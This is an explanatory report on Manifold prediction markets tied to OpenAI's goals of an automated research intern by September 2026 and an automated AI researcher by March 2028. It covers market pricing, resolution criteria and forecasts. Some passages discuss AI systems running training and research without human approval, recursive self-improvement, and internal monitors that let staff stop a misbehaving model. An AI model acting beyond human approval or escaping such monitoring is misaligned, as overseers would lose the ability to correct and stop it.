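# Manifold markets on OpenAI's goals of an AI research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028

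## What OpenAI promised and how Manifold turns a promise into a market

Manifold is a prediction-market website where any user can write a question about the future and other users trade on the answer with mana (Ṁ), the site's play money. A market's price can be read as a probability. At 30%, a share that pays Ṁ1 if the answer is yes costs about Ṁ0.30. Promises with deadlines suit this format, and OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, made two on 28 October 2025. It aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

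Both goals describe software that would do the work of the people who build it. If AI systems improved their successors, progress could accelerate in a self-reinforcing way, which researchers call an intelligence explosion. That possibility is why people are interested in traders' forecasts for OpenAI's dates. OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached the first goal, but whether such an announcement is enough to settle a market depends on how the question is worded.

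### The livestream of 28 October 2025

Chief executive Sam Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki presented the goals in an hour-long livestream. Bellan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028* that OpenAI finalised its change into a public benefit corporation the same day. The livestream began with research and covered the corporate change later (OpenAI, 2025).

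Pachocki began by measuring progress by how long a person would need to do the tasks that a model can do. He estimated this time at about five hours for the models of the time, citing their results against the best contestants at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming competition. He expected it to keep growing quickly, partly from better algorithms and larger training runs, and partly from test-time compute, the computation a model uses to think about a problem after training. For a problem that really mattered, such as a scientific breakthrough, he thought it reasonable to use entire data centres.

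By September 2026, OpenAI planned to have "quite capable AI research interns" that would use a significant amount of compute to meaningfully speed up its own researchers. For March 2028, Pachocki named a system that could complete bigger research projects on its own and a "fully automated AI researcher" in the same sentence, without making clear whether these are one system or two. Altman described the goals more loosely, as an "intern-level AI research assistant" and then a "legitimate AI researcher". Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, took the second goal to mean original research from start to finish. Pachocki also warned that the planned system is "not to be confused with a human who researches AI", a remark that appears in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute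 Push*.

Neither man attached an amount of computing power to either goal when presenting them. In a separate part of the broadcast, on infrastructure, Altman put OpenAI's commitments at a little over 30 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, a financial obligation of about $1.4 trillion over many years. He also described an aspiration, which he stressed was not yet a commitment, to build one gigawatt a week at about $20 billion per gigawatt over the equipment's five-year life. He linked the two subjects, since the research plan needs the infrastructure. But the intern goal was no more specific than "a significant amount of compute", and a system that helped researchers only at enormous expense would arguably meet it.

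Both speakers allowed for failure. Pachocki said of the dates that OpenAI "may be quite wrong about them", and Altman said, "We have set goals and missed them miserably before." Altman called the two goals plausible, and later in the broadcast he gave the company "a realistic shot" at a very important step forward by September 2026. Some coverage conveyed less of this caution. The Information described Pachocki's statement as a "very specific prediction", and Bellan wrote that OpenAI was "tracking toward" both systems. A company can sensibly organise its work around a goal whether it has a 30% or an 80% chance of meeting it. OpenAI gave no probability for either date, and a market tries to supply one.

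Altman said at the opening that he thought it "very much in the public interest" to discuss OpenAI's specific research goals with unusual openness. Marketing AI Institute's *How OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Researcher Could Reshape the Economy* quotes him giving the same reason and mentioning the "extraordinary potential impacts" of the 2028 system. He gave a more practical reason after a viewer asked when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. He said people use the term in too many ways, and that it is more useful to name a date for a true automated AI researcher "and define what that means" than to seek a definition of AGI that satisfies everyone.

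That is a fair argument for dated goals, but in presenting them, neither man listed tasks that the intern must complete, named a benchmark, or said how much of a project the 2028 system must do without help. Anyone who wanted to bet on the goals had to decide what would count as meeting them.

### Writing the question

On Manifold, this job falls to the market's creator, who writes the resolution criteria (the conditions under which the market pays out YES or NO) and normally also rules on whether they were met. Under the rules of Manifold's *5-Year Super-Exponential Intelligence Explosion by 2040?*, as is usual for a hard question, the creator decides at their own discretion, and the site's moderators step in if necessary.

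The creator of a market on a company's promise must choose between a claim-based criterion, under which the market resolves YES when the company says it has reached the goal, and a capability-based one, which requires evidence that the system can do the work. Claim-based criteria are easy to check. One example is Manifold's *Any frontier AI company states AI fully managed >$1M training run*, whose text cites OpenAI's intern target. It resolves YES if OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind publicly states by the end of 2027 that an AI agent started and managed a training run costing more than $1 million, with no human approving the individual steps. To resolve it, someone has to find an official post or report but doesn't have to inspect the training run.

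Markets on capability need more elaborate resolution rules. In Manifold's *Will AI Research Be Mostly Autonomous By June 1 2027?*, three judges will review the top 20 AI research papers published in December 2026. For each paper, they ask whether a person gave an AI agent one high-level goal and the agent then carried out the whole project, from the literature review to the write-up. As a working test, they consider whether the human's hands-on contribution would fit into fewer than ten short instructions. A project counts as a NO if the researcher debugged alongside the agent and made the scientific decisions, even if the agent did 80% of the typing. The market resolves YES if at least ten of the 20 papers pass.

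These criteria are careful, but they still depend on the judgment of a few people. The creator has a $1,000 side bet on NO with the founder of the company Archivara and intends to trade in the market too, though he promises to follow the judges' votes. As of 24 March 2026, he had named one of the three judges. Other creators rely on their own opinion instead of a panel. For example, one option in Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?*, a market with 248 traders, reads "I will think that computer use has significantly improved since 2025". That market's creator also adds clarifications to the criteria as questions come up, so the final criteria may be longer than the ones traders bet on in January.

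The arrangement can fail if the creator leaves. Manifold's *Will OpenAI hint at or claim to have AGI by 2025 end?* had about 1,700 traders by December 2024, but its creator's account no longer existed, and traders were asking in the comments who would resolve it. The words "hint at" leave a lot to that person's judgment, even though claim-based questions are supposed to be easy to resolve. One trader had already asked whether an OpenAI employee's joke might count.

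### How a bet moves the price

In a market with two dozen traders, someone who wants to buy may find nobody to sell to them. The essay *Designing Prediction Markets* explains the usual solution, a market maker, which is a party that always stands ready to take the other side of a trade. On a financial exchange, this is a firm that might buy YES shares at $0.60 and sell them at $0.65, keeping the difference. Manifold uses a formula instead of a firm.

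The market holds a pool of YES and NO shares. One YES share and one NO share are together always worth exactly Ṁ1, because one will pay Ṁ1 and the other nothing. The market can therefore convert any sum of mana into equal numbers of YES and NO shares. The code library *prediction_market*, on docs.rs, includes this step in its version of Manifold's method. When a trader bets on YES, their mana enters the pool as new pairs of shares, and they take out enough YES shares to return the product of the pool's two holdings to its value before the bet.

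Suppose a pool holds 100 YES and 100 NO shares, and there are no fees. The product of the two share counts is 10,000. The price of YES is the number of NO shares divided by the total number of shares in the pool, which here is 100 ÷ 200, or 50%. A trader then bets Ṁ50 on YES.

1. The Ṁ50 becomes 50 YES and 50 NO shares, so the pool holds 150 of each.
2. To restore the product to 10,000 with 150 NO shares, the pool must hold 10,000 ÷ 150 = 66.67 YES shares.
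3. The trader receives the difference, 150 − 66.67 = 83.33 YES shares.
4. The new price is 150 ÷ (150 + 66.67), or about 69%.

The trader has paid an average of Ṁ0.60 a share. The price rose from Ṁ0.50 to Ṁ0.69 a share during the purchase, so someone who believes the true chance is 69% would stop buying here. If the market resolves YES, the shares pay Ṁ83.33, a profit of Ṁ33.33. If it resolves NO, the trader loses the Ṁ50. Later trades do not change these amounts. Manifold's *Guide to Market Types* gives as the benefit of this design that 100 YES shares always return 100 mana if YES wins. According to Manifold's *Guide to YES/NO markets* (2022), YES/NO markets from before 15 March 2022 used a different system, a variant of the pari-mutuel betting used at racetracks, in which winners share a common pot.

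Now suppose a second trader thinks 50% was right all along. A bet of Ṁ33.33 on NO brings the pool back to 100 and 100, and buys 83.33 NO shares at Ṁ0.40 each. The two traders have put in Ṁ83.33 between them, and whoever is right will collect all of it. On average, traders profit from correcting a wrong price. This is the basic reason to take prediction markets seriously, though it depends on someone paying attention to the market.

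The full formula is slightly more general. If the pool holds *y* YES shares and *n* NO shares, Manifold keeps the weighted geometric mean *y*^*p* × *n*^(1−*p*) constant, where *p* is the probability that the creator chose at the start. The price of YES is then *pn* ÷ (*pn* + (1−*p*)*y*). This price equals *p* when the pool holds equal numbers of YES and NO shares, so a creator can open a market at 20% with equal numbers of each. Setting *p* to one half gives the constant product used in the example.

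A bet moves the price less when the pool holds more mana, that is, when the market has more liquidity. The same Ṁ50 in a pool of 1,000 YES and 1,000 NO shares moves the price from 50% to only 52.4%. In the small pool, Ṁ300 would take it to 94%. Bets of about that size caused jumps in a market on a public statement about the risk of human extinction from AI, before the statement came out. According to *A Manifold market leaked the AI extinction statement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, bets of around 300 mana, then worth about $3, made the price jump, and other traders kept pushing it back down. Two users, one of them the market's creator, were placing growing bets on YES. The early jumps were leaked news of the statement, which the other traders mistook for noise. Anyone inside OpenAI who traded on the company's goals would have the same kind of advantage, and in a thin market other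 traders could not tell from the price alone whether a jump reflected inside knowledge.

Play money also limits a Manifold trader's losses to a balance of mana and some reputation on the site. The Information compares Manifold with Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest prediction markets, where traders can lose real money.

### The markets themselves

About fifteen searches by title, goal, creator and newsletter found no Manifold page for a market on either of OpenAI's two goals. This report therefore cannot give the wording, prices or outcomes of any such markets, and uses markets on related questions instead.

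Three of these Manifold markets are close to the intern goal. *AI for AI 1* is about when an AI will manage "intern-level" machine-learning engineering, which its creator explains as a model one could use instead of hiring an intern. *When will an OpenAI model achieve a High risk level* uses OpenAI's own safety framework, where "High" in the self-improvement category means a model as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. *What will be the best OpenAI-Proof Q&A score by Dec 31, 2026?* uses a benchmark of AI research skill. The markets on mostly autonomous research and on the $1 million training run are closer to the 2028 goal. *Software Intelligence Explosion by 2040?* and *Will there be an intelligence explosion before 2035?* are directly about the larger consequence.

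| Market | What settles it | Traders | Price | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI for AI 1 | Creator's judgement | 32 | 78% by 1 January 2027 | 9 May 2026 |
| High self-improvement risk | OpenAI's own report | 3 | Separate price for each half-year | 13 December 2025 |
| OpenAI-Proof Q&A | Best reported score | 15 | Likeliest band 30–40%, at 20% | 9 May 2026 |
| Research mostly autonomous | Three judges | 25 | 11% | 24 March 2026 |
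| $1 million training run | A company's official statement | 2 | 31% | 9 May 2026 |
| Software explosion by 2040 | Creator, on strong evidence | 7 | 66% | 7 February 2026 |
| Explosion before 2035 | Creator, on strong evidence | 12 | 59% | 9 January 2025 |

The trader counts matter as much as the prices, because the 31% price in a market with two traders is little more than the view of whoever bet last. Even the benchmark market, which has the most mechanical resolution of the seven, depends on OpenAI's cooperation, since it resolves as ambiguous if no results for 2026 appear.

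*AI for AI 1* has the most traders. In May 2026, its option on whether intern-level AI had existed by 1 January 2026 was still open and priced at 75%. Because that date had passed, traders were guessing how the creator would judge systems they could already use, rather than forecasting technical progress.

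## Judging whether the September 2026 goal was met

Whoever resolves a market starts with its text. No Manifold market on the intern goal has turned up, but the creator of one would have had to define "by September" and "intern", then check the evidence OpenAI published against those definitions.

### What "by September" means

Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) quotes Altman on the October 2025 livestream, where he called it plausible that OpenAI would have its intern-level assistant "by September of next year". Strictly, "by September" means before the month begins, but many people would allow until the 30th. OpenAI's announcement, *Research acceleration* (2026), came on 6 September, after the first deadline but before the second.

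Under a claim-based criterion, the outcome depends on whether the deadline is 31 August or 30 September, because OpenAI made its claim on 6 September. Under a capability-based criterion, the date of the post hardly matters, because the evidence in it is older. The usage figures run to mid-August and the success rates to July, so if they show that the intern exists, it existed before September. OpenAI wrote that it had "now reached the goal" but did not say on what day. A market creator can prevent a dispute over the deadline by writing "before 1 October 2026" into the criteria.

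### What counts as an intern

OpenAI's description of the intern changed twice in eleven months. In October 2025, its leaders described interns that would use a lot of compute to speed up the company's researchers. In a March 2026 interview with MIT Technology Review, Pachocki described an "autonomous" intern. In September 2026, OpenAI defined a research intern as a system that handles "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

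Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out the qualifiers in that sentence: the tasks are well-defined, a human is steering, and the work lasts days rather than months. This standard is clearly easier to meet than the March description, because a system that needs correcting every hour can still work under human direction, but an autonomous system has to work alone once it has a problem.

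The September definition is harder to call a retreat from the original goal. Human interns also work under direction on tasks that someone else has chosen, and Pachocki had promised help for researchers rather than a replacement. The definition also adds a task length of a few days, which neither he nor Altman had specified when presenting the goal. That length is demanding, since Pachocki had said the models of October 2025 could handle tasks of about five hours.

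OpenAI researcher Noam Brown applied a different test in July 2026, when he told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6, then the company's latest announced model, over a human research intern for most tasks. This comparison can be made without defining autonomy, and it is probably close to what most traders would understand by "intern". But another researcher might have answered differently, and Brown works for the company that set the goal.

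### What OpenAI measured

Most of the figures in the September post measure how much OpenAI's researchers use coding agents, AI systems that write and run code over many steps. OpenAI added up the agents' running time, converted it into eight-hour workdays and compared the total with human labour. By mid-August, the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June.

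A researcher who keeps four agents running for six hours uses three agent-workdays in one day. An agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach still adds a workday to the total. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the ratio therefore measures how much work OpenAI is handing to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

The spending figures have the same limitation. In mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 a day of inference, the computation needed to run a trained model, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. OpenAI valued inference at the prices it charges outside customers, which may differ from its own costs. Emberson's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, found that growth had only recently reached that pace. By October, the median was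 $2,400 a day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

Researchers would probably not increase their use this quickly if the agents did not help them. The spending also fits the "significant amount of compute" that Pachocki mentioned in 2025, but it does not show which tasks the agents can finish.

OpenAI drew a random 2% sample of conversations from January to July. An AI classifier estimated how long each task would take a human and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI excluded tasks with an uncertain outcome. It found that success rates had generally risen across several bands of task length.

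A follow-up report from OpenAI on 18 November put numbers on the trend. Between March and October, as The Rundown AI reports, the share of tasks that agents completed without anyone stepping in rose as follows:

| Time a human would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Part of this rise may have come from the researchers, because the mix of tasks changed over the period. People who learn which tasks agents are good at will delegate more of them, which raises the success rate even if the models stay the same.

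The longer of these bands ends at eight hours, or one working day. "A few days" suggests about 16 to 32 hours of work, so none of these figures covers the hardest part of OpenAI's definition. In October, the success rate for 4–8 hour tasks was about three-quarters of the rate for 2–4 hour tasks. As a rough extrapolation, if each further doubling of length reduced success by the same proportion, agents would complete about 20% of 16–32 hour tasks unaided. The same calculation with the March figures gives about 4%.

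These are guesses, and they leave out tasks that agents finish with help, which the September definition allows. They do show that the definition is incomplete, because OpenAI wrote that the system "can" carry out such tasks without saying how often it must succeed. One success in five might be useful when attempts are cheap and failures are easy to spot, but few people would be satisfied with that rate from a human intern.

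OpenAI reported that over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks. This figure leaves out failures and counts a one-line correction the same as an hour of joint debugging. It is compatible with work under human direction but weakens the case for calling the system autonomous, even though agents completed the remaining successful tasks without help.

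OpenAI also sorted the agents' output using Epoch AI's classification of AI research work, which runs from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the tokens, the fragments of text that models produce. Counting tokens probably understates planning, since abandoning a project takes one sentence and carrying it out takes thousands of lines of code. But OpenAI states that people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. Most laboratories treat their interns the same way, so the lack of planning is only weak evidence that the 2026 goal was missed.

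Some of the best evidence that interns sped up researchers, as originally promised, is less formal. Attendance fell in 2026 at the office hours that several teams held to help colleagues with their experiments, and one team stopped holding them. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, though OpenAI notes that its available compute had also grown significantly.

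The agents' abilities are also uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they failed 75% of complex inference coding tasks. Judging the intern on monitoring training runs would therefore lead to a different verdict from judging it on difficult engineering.

### The same evidence under different criteria

The answer to whether OpenAI met its goal depends on which of these tests the market's creator wrote down.

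| Criterion | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI claims success by 30 September | YES | It did so on 6 September |
| OpenAI claims success before 1 September | NO | The claim came too late |
| The system does well-defined tasks of up to a day, with human direction | YES | Agents completed some 4–8 hour tasks, often with help |
| The system does tasks of a few days, with human direction | Not shown | The reported success rates stop at 8 hours |
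| The system does research autonomously | Disputed | People often intervened, but not always |
| The creator would choose it over an intern | Creator's opinion | Brown would, for most tasks |

The claim-based rows need little interpretation, because OpenAI published its claim on its own website and explicitly referred to the goal it had announced the previous autumn. Claims are not always this clear. In Manifold's market on whether OpenAI would hint at or claim AGI by the end of 2025, excluding a particular system from OpenAI's licences to Microsoft would count as a hint. A resolver would have to interpret a contract to apply that rule.

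Under a capability-based criterion, the resolver also needs a rule for missing evidence. If the market resolves YES only when evidence shows that OpenAI's agents can complete tasks of several days, it should resolve NO if no such results have been published by the deadline, even if the agents could do the work. A creator who finds this too harsh could allow a few extra months for evidence to appear, as long as the criteria say so from the start.

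The creator's judgement matters most when the criteria only repeat OpenAI's phrase. Suppose a market from November 2025 asked whether OpenAI would have "an automated AI research intern by September 2026", with no further detail. It seems fairer to resolve it by what a reasonable trader would have understood by "intern" at the time of the bet. The creator could instead adopt the September definition, since the goal and the term were both OpenAI's, but the traders bet ten months before that definition existed, and OpenAI wrote it when it already knew what its system could do. I expect most creators would resolve YES on the traders' reading, because an intern works under supervision and often needs help.

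### A 43% chance after the announcement

The word "autonomous" makes that answer much less certain. In October 2026, after OpenAI's announcement, the forecasting company FutureSearch gave a 43% probability to a milestone that requires an "autonomous" system able to take on research problems. Its main reason for doubt was "deep ambiguity" over whether the announced system met the requirements. It also lowered the figure slightly after considering when AI companies would achieve, and admit to, experiment loops without human steering.

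By then, a claim-based market with a deadline of 30 September should have been close to 100%. Two forecasters could accept every number in the September post, agree about what OpenAI's agents can do, and still produce the difference of more than 50 percentage points, because they are answering different questions.

If the milestone leaves time for later systems, FutureSearch's 43% combines the chance that the September system qualifies with the chance that a later one does instead. For example, a forecaster might see a 30% chance that a judge accepts the September announcement and, if not, a 20% chance that a later system qualifies in time. The total is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20, or 44%. So someone who thought OpenAI's announcement probably fell short could still arrive at about FutureSearch's number.

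On Manifold, a clarification from the market's creator would move a price like this more than most news about AI would. The price could rise towards 100% if the creator accepted occasional human corrections, or fall well below 43% if the creator ruled them out. Traders who want to forecast technology would benefit from asking for such clarifications before they bet.

### OpenAI as its own examiner

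Gear Live objects that OpenAI itself chose the goal, defined it, took the measurements and announced the result. Gear Live also says the evidence is mostly about spending.

OpenAI was fairly open about the limits of its methods. It called its measurements "still preliminary" and warned that the overall pace of research would probably not keep up with the figures for coding and experiments. Its "researchers" include people who build infrastructure or manage projects, and its usage data cover most but not all agent use. It also published the intervention rate, even though leaving it out would have made the account more flattering.

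The larger problem is the step from the measurements to the conclusion that the goal was met. OpenAI wrote that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements", but it did not say what result would have counted as failure. Outsiders also cannot check the classifier's decisions, because the conversations are private. An independent assessment would only partly solve this. The evaluation organisation METR published one on AI research at Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, on 5 November, but according to The Rundown AI, Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

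OpenAI's grading of its own work is a serious weakness in the evidence for a market that resolves on what the AI can do. It doesn't prevent a market from resolving on whether OpenAI claims success, since that claim is what traders were trying to predict. But the price of such a market partly reflects how willing OpenAI is to declare success, so a reader who treats it as a forecast of AI capabilities will probably be too optimistic.

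### A question that outlived its date

Nobody applied the criteria for Manifold's *AI for AI 1*, the older market on "intern-level" machine-learning engineering. Its creator warned that the market would "resolve somewhat subjectively" and listed some things a suitable model should be able to do. These included turning a paper into a rough working implementation, possibly with bugs, and experimenting with an existing model's settings and graphing the results.

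This is a modest list by the standards of 2026, when OpenAI's agents were completing some research tasks that would take a person most of a day. The market's creator would have had plenty of evidence to settle the option for 1 January 2026. Yet Manifold's page showed that option at 75% on 3 July 2025, and a copy from 9 May 2026, four months after the date had passed, shows the same price. The other prices, the number of traders and the Ṁ8,618 total beside it are also identical. Unless the later copy is of an outdated page, it seems nobody had traded in ten months.

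The creator had resolved the option for 1 January 2025 as NO, so the market had received some attention early on. At that price, a trader who was sure of a YES for 2026 could have expected a return of about 33%, but would have had to wait for a decision with no fixed date, and the creator might have disagreed. The market was also small, and quite possibly nobody looked.

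## Judging and pricing the March 2028 goal

The deadline for the automated AI researcher is more than a year away, so traders in a market on it would have to forecast both the technology and OpenAI's behaviour. No Manifold market on this goal has been found either, so the criteria and price of any such market are unknown. Anyone writing one would have to decide more than for an intern market, because OpenAI has not said how long or difficult the researcher's projects must be.

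### What the goal leaves undecided

Descriptions of the goal differ most on human involvement. In October 2025, Pachocki spoke of a "fully automated" researcher, and Bellan reported it that way. The Information described the goal only as systems that can do "more advanced AI research" than an intern. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that it wants a researcher that "can work under human supervision". A market with The Information's wording might resolve YES after a modest improvement on the intern. A market that required a "fully automated" researcher might resolve NO even if the system worked alone for months and then reported to a person.

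Supervision can mean anything from a manager picking a topic and reading the final results to a colleague redesigning the experiment every hour. Only the hourly redesign suggests that the system can't do the research.

A criterion that rules out all human involvement could also make the market resolve NO because of OpenAI's safety controls. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes internal monitoring that alerts staff to possible misbehaviour by the model so that they can stop its work. OpenAI would presumably keep such controls on an automated researcher, however capable it was. Counting only human corrections to the research as involvement would avoid this problem.

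The creator should also say whether a system that only OpenAI's staff can use counts. It probably should, since the goal is about OpenAI's own research. OpenAI can use a system internally for weeks before releasing it. For example, it had early evidence of Astra's hacking abilities by 7 August 2026 and released Astra on 3 September. An automated researcher that OpenAI finishes in March 2028 might not become public until May, or at all. If internal systems count, the creator should allow some extra time after the deadline for news of them to come out.

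Someone has to certify whether OpenAI has met the goal. OpenAI has the best information and the most obvious interest in a favourable answer. Outside evaluators are more independent, but they need the company's permission to see its systems and to publish what they find. A Manifold creator can't force either of them to release evidence, so the criteria should specify how the market resolves if the evidence stays private.

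OpenAI may also redefine the goal before the deadline, as it did with the intern goal. A market on what OpenAI will claim can accept an easier definition, but a market on capability should use a definition fixed on the day trading opens. If OpenAI postpones the goal to 2029, both markets should resolve NO unless OpenAI has already met the original deadline.

### Three ways to test for an automated researcher

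Manifold's market on mostly autonomous research has the most careful rules on human supervision. It allows fewer than ten short human instructions per paper, and within that limit a person may still approve, reject or "minimally redirect" the agent's work at natural checkpoints. The market stood at 11% on 24 March 2026, with 25 traders.

A low price is compatible with a great deal of automated research, because ten of the top 20 papers of December 2026 must pass. If agents were producing 30% of the best AI papers in this way, and the 20 were a random draw from those papers, ten or more would pass only about 5% of the time. If the share were 40%, the chance would still be only 24%.

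The test would miss anything OpenAI keeps private, and the judges will depend on researchers' accounts of how they worked. Papers from December may also describe work done months earlier with weaker models. The criteria do not explain how to choose the top 20. Since OpenAI's deadline comes 15 months after those papers, a NO would be only weak evidence that the company will miss it.

The market on autonomously managed training runs resolves based on a company's official statement, so nobody has to judge papers. It stood at 31% on 9 May 2026, with two traders. Its title and one-sentence summary require a run costing more than $1 million, but the detailed criteria on Manifold require more than $10 million. If a company announced a $3 million run, traders could reasonably disagree about how the market should resolve. An automated pipeline that turns research papers into forecasting questions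 wrote the question and estimated a 28% probability for the $10 million version.

Other parts of the criteria are more precise. The agent must choose at least one important training parameter, such as the learning rate, and be able to change settings without a human reviewing each change. A person may approve the project at the start, but if the agent pauses the run, it must be able to resume without permission.

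OpenAI has already made a similar-sounding statement. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company said Astra was its first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising its training. That alone does not satisfy the criteria, because supervising a run is different from starting it and having the authority to change it. It does suggest companies are willing to talk about this kind of automation.

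This market would resolve NO for an AI that has excellent research ideas but needs human approval before spending $10 million. It could also resolve YES for an agent that manages training runs well but can't work out what to investigate next. Running experiments is only one part of research, and arguably one of the easier parts to automate.

A third approach uses thresholds from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, which OpenAI set for its own safety decisions. The framework tracks AI self-improvement as one of three areas of dangerous capability. Its "High" level is roughly an engineering assistant for every researcher, and the level above, "Critical", means fully automated AI research and development. A model can reach "Critical" by being a superhuman research scientist, or by making improvements like the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 in a fifth of the time they took in 2024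 and keeping up that pace for several months.

Manifold's market covers only "High". On 13 December 2025, with three traders, it gave a 46% chance for "Before H1 2028" and 59% for "Before H2 2028". Read literally, those cutoffs are 1 January and 1 July 2028, so OpenAI's deadline falls between them. But "High" is closer to the intern goal than to the 2028 goal, which "Critical" would match better.

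Astra reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in September 2026, but that does not settle any question about self-improvement. Google DeepMind has similar alert levels for AI research, and its Gemini 4 Argon model had not reached them. In October 2026, FutureSearch estimated a roughly 31% chance that DeepMind would report reaching one before the end of 2027.

Even a market on "Critical" would not resolve YES for an automated researcher that was only as good as a typical human one. The market could also resolve YES while hundreds of people were still steering the work, if new models arrived five times as fast. OpenAI can also revise the thresholds. In the April 2025 version, it replaced a somewhat similar category called Model Autonomy with the self-improvement category.

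A creator could combine the better parts of these markets. For example, the system might have to complete three projects by 31 March 2028, each of which would take a skilled researcher three months, with fewer than ten human corrections per project. Internal projects would count. OpenAI would have until 30 September 2028 to publish the evidence, and two named outside researchers would judge it. These numbers are arbitrary, but traders would know what they were betting on.

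### Building a price

The probability that such a market resolves YES has two parts. One is the chance that the system exists in time, multiplied by the chance that OpenAI says so if it exists, and by the chance that the resolver then accepts it. The other is the chance of a YES even though the system does not exist. In symbols:

P(YES) = P(exists) × P(announced | exists) × P(accepted | exists and announced) + P(does not exist) × P(YES | does not exist)

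The vertical bar means "given that". The probabilities below are illustrative, and "exists" means that OpenAI has a supervised researcher that can complete projects lasting months.

| Step | Market on OpenAI's claim | Market on outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| System exists by the deadline | 50% | 50% |
| OpenAI announces it in time, if it exists | 85% | 85% |
| Resolver accepts the announcement | 95% | 60% |
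| YES with the capability | 40% | 26% |
| Chance of YES if the system does not exist | 30% | 4% |
| YES without the capability | 15% | 2% |
| Total | 55% | 28% |

The two totals differ by about 28 percentage points, although both columns use the same forecast of the technology. Much of the difference comes from the chance that OpenAI announces success early or under an easier definition. The table's 30% for that chance is a guess, but the chance is clearly not negligible, because OpenAI defined the intern in the same post that announced it had one.

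An 85% chance of a timely announcement seems reasonable. OpenAI has promised to keep publishing its progress towards recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems improve their successors, but it made an exception for security and proprietary information. The first automated researcher would be a valuable secret, and announcing it might bring new regulation.

Acceptance is harder to estimate. FutureSearch gave the intern milestone a 43% chance after OpenAI's announcement, so a confident claim may not satisfy a strict definition. The 60% in the table allows for the chance that judges will find the published evidence too thin.

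The same numbers limit how much good news about AI should raise the price. A trader certain that the system would exist should pay no more than about Ṁ0.81 for a YES share in the claim market, or Ṁ0.51 in the evidence market. To a trader certain that it would not exist, those shares would still be worth Ṁ0.30 and Ṁ0.04.

### Evidence for an early date

In *Import AI 455*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of AI research and development with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more (Clark, 2026). He meant a system that could plausibly build its own successor, a higher standard than OpenAI's supervised researcher. But his forecast covers the whole industry and allows nine more months than OpenAI's goal.

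He did not expect this to happen in 2026. If the 60% covers 2027 and 2028, and the chance of it happening in a given month, if it hasn't already, stays constant, the probability by the end of March 2028 is about 44%. If the monthly chance rises over time, the probability by that date is lower.

Clark's main argument was that AI research is mostly engineering. People scale up a system, see what breaks and fix it, and they only occasionally need an idea as original as the transformer, the design behind modern language models. He thought AI could not yet invent radically new ideas but might not need to.

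He supported this with many test results. On an Anthropic task that involves speeding up the training of a small language model, the average speedup rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a speedup of four times. The results were weaker when AI agents had to fine-tune small models to do better on benchmarks, where the best agents scored 25–28%, against 51% for human teams.

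Clark also used METR's estimates of the longest tasks AI can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a person. That length rose from 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in early 2026, doubling roughly every four to five months. Reaching a three-month project, or about 500 working hours, would take another 5.4 doublings. At the same pace, that would happen between late 2027 and spring 2028, close to OpenAI's March 2028 goal. But the estimates are for a 50% success rate on tasks that are easier to score than open-ended research.

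The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has changed its forecast dates several times in 2026. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

A simple model the AI Futures Project published in August shows how much these dates depend on how fast AI's coding speedup grows. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making coding twice as fast, that the speedup beyond normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speedup. The extra speedup therefore had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. That puts the automated coder in May 2028, just after OpenAI's deadline. A doubling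 time of 3.6 months, which fits surveys of Anthropic's staff, puts it in November 2027.

In November, the group's forecasts shifted to much earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. Roughly, a company with such AI researchers would rather rely on them alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Such a system at OpenAI would easily meet the 2028 goal.

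The biggest reason for the change was METR's report on Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. Their simpler extrapolations now give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

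These methods are less independent than they look, because several start from the same estimate of current progress. METR said it would not be surprised if the true overall speedup were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors. The evidence is also about Anthropic, which could build an automated researcher in 2027 and OpenAI could still miss its deadline.

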